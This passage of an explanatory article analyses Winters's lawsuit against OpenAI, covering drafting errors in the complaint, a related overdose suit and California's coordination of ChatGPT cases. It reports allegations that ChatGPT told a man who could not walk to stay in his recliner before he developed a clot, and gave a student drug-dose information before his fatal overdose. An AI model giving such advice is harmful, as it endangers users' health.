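Parts of the complaint describe a different case from Winters's. Besides mentioning a "fatal injury" in the paragraph on jurisdiction, the lawyers bring most of the claims under statutes that let a dead person's representatives continue his lawsuit. They ask for damages as "successors-in-interest", although Winters is alive and suing for himself. In one paragraph they write that OpenAI sold ChatGPT throughout "Canada and the United States", while in the parallel paragraphs they write California. They also request automatic termination of conversations about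 self-harm, which is not an issue in his case.

Courts usually let plaintiffs correct errors like these. But the passage about delusions needs to be rewritten, because it is in the section where the lawyers explain what an ordinary consumer would expect of ChatGPT. They should have written that a consumer would not expect it to tell a man who can't walk to stay in his recliner.

The claim about unlicensed medicine contains a stranger mistake. California exempts some unlicensed practitioners, but not those who willfully diagnose or treat people in ways that risk serious harm. The lawyers want to show that OpenAI doesn't qualify for the exemption, but they write that the defendants "did not" diagnose or treat people in this way, which, read literally, contradicts the rest of the claim.

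### Was this the first such case?

Jezebel's headline called this OpenAI's first lawsuit over "near-deadly" medical advice, which is true only in the sense that Winters survived. Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave him information about drug doses and interactions. Tech Justice Law listed the resulting suit, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, as active on May 12, 2026, ten weeks before the date on Winters's complaint. According to ArentFox Schiff, that suit also alleges unlicensed practice of medicine and seeks to pause ChatGPT Health.

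A California judge had already grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" in February. That casts doubt on the product liability part of ArentFox Schiff's suggestion that Winters's case may be the first to test whether product liability and negligence per se can apply to a chatbot's design. The case is more unusual for its claim about mental privacy and its use of the 2026 statute.

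Cause may be easier to prove in the Nelson case, because a wrong answer about drugs can lead directly to an overdose. Winters has to connect advice about resting to a clot that could have formed for other reasons. But he can testify about what he believed and what he would have done with better advice, and OpenAI's lawyers can question him about both.

### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, no formal answer from OpenAI or ruling on Winters's claims had come to light. It is also unconfirmed whether his case has joined Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which California manages similar suits against OpenAI together in San Francisco.

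ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has consolidated his case with the others. This needs confirmation, because the article gives no docket number for the case and wrongly dates the dysautonomia diagnosis to June 2024. Suits also don't join the coordination automatically. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the judge who approved the coordination in February left out one suit because the court had no evidence of proper notice.

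Winters's case will probably join the coordinated proceeding against OpenAI if it hasn't already. The coordinated suits allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI supported the coordination. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that many of Tech Justice Law's earlier suits were part of the proceeding and that the group expected four new ones to join. The article doesn't name Winters. It also describes new suits by eight state attorneys general, who blame OpenAI for harms including dangerous medical advice.

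Coordinating the suits would let Winters's lawyers share the work of obtaining OpenAI's internal records, and one judge could decide whether GPT-4o counts as a product. But the lawyers who requested coordination called the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation" and based their request on claims of dependency and delusions. The other suits are unlikely to produce much evidence about what caused a blood clot, so Winters would still have to prove causation largely on his own.
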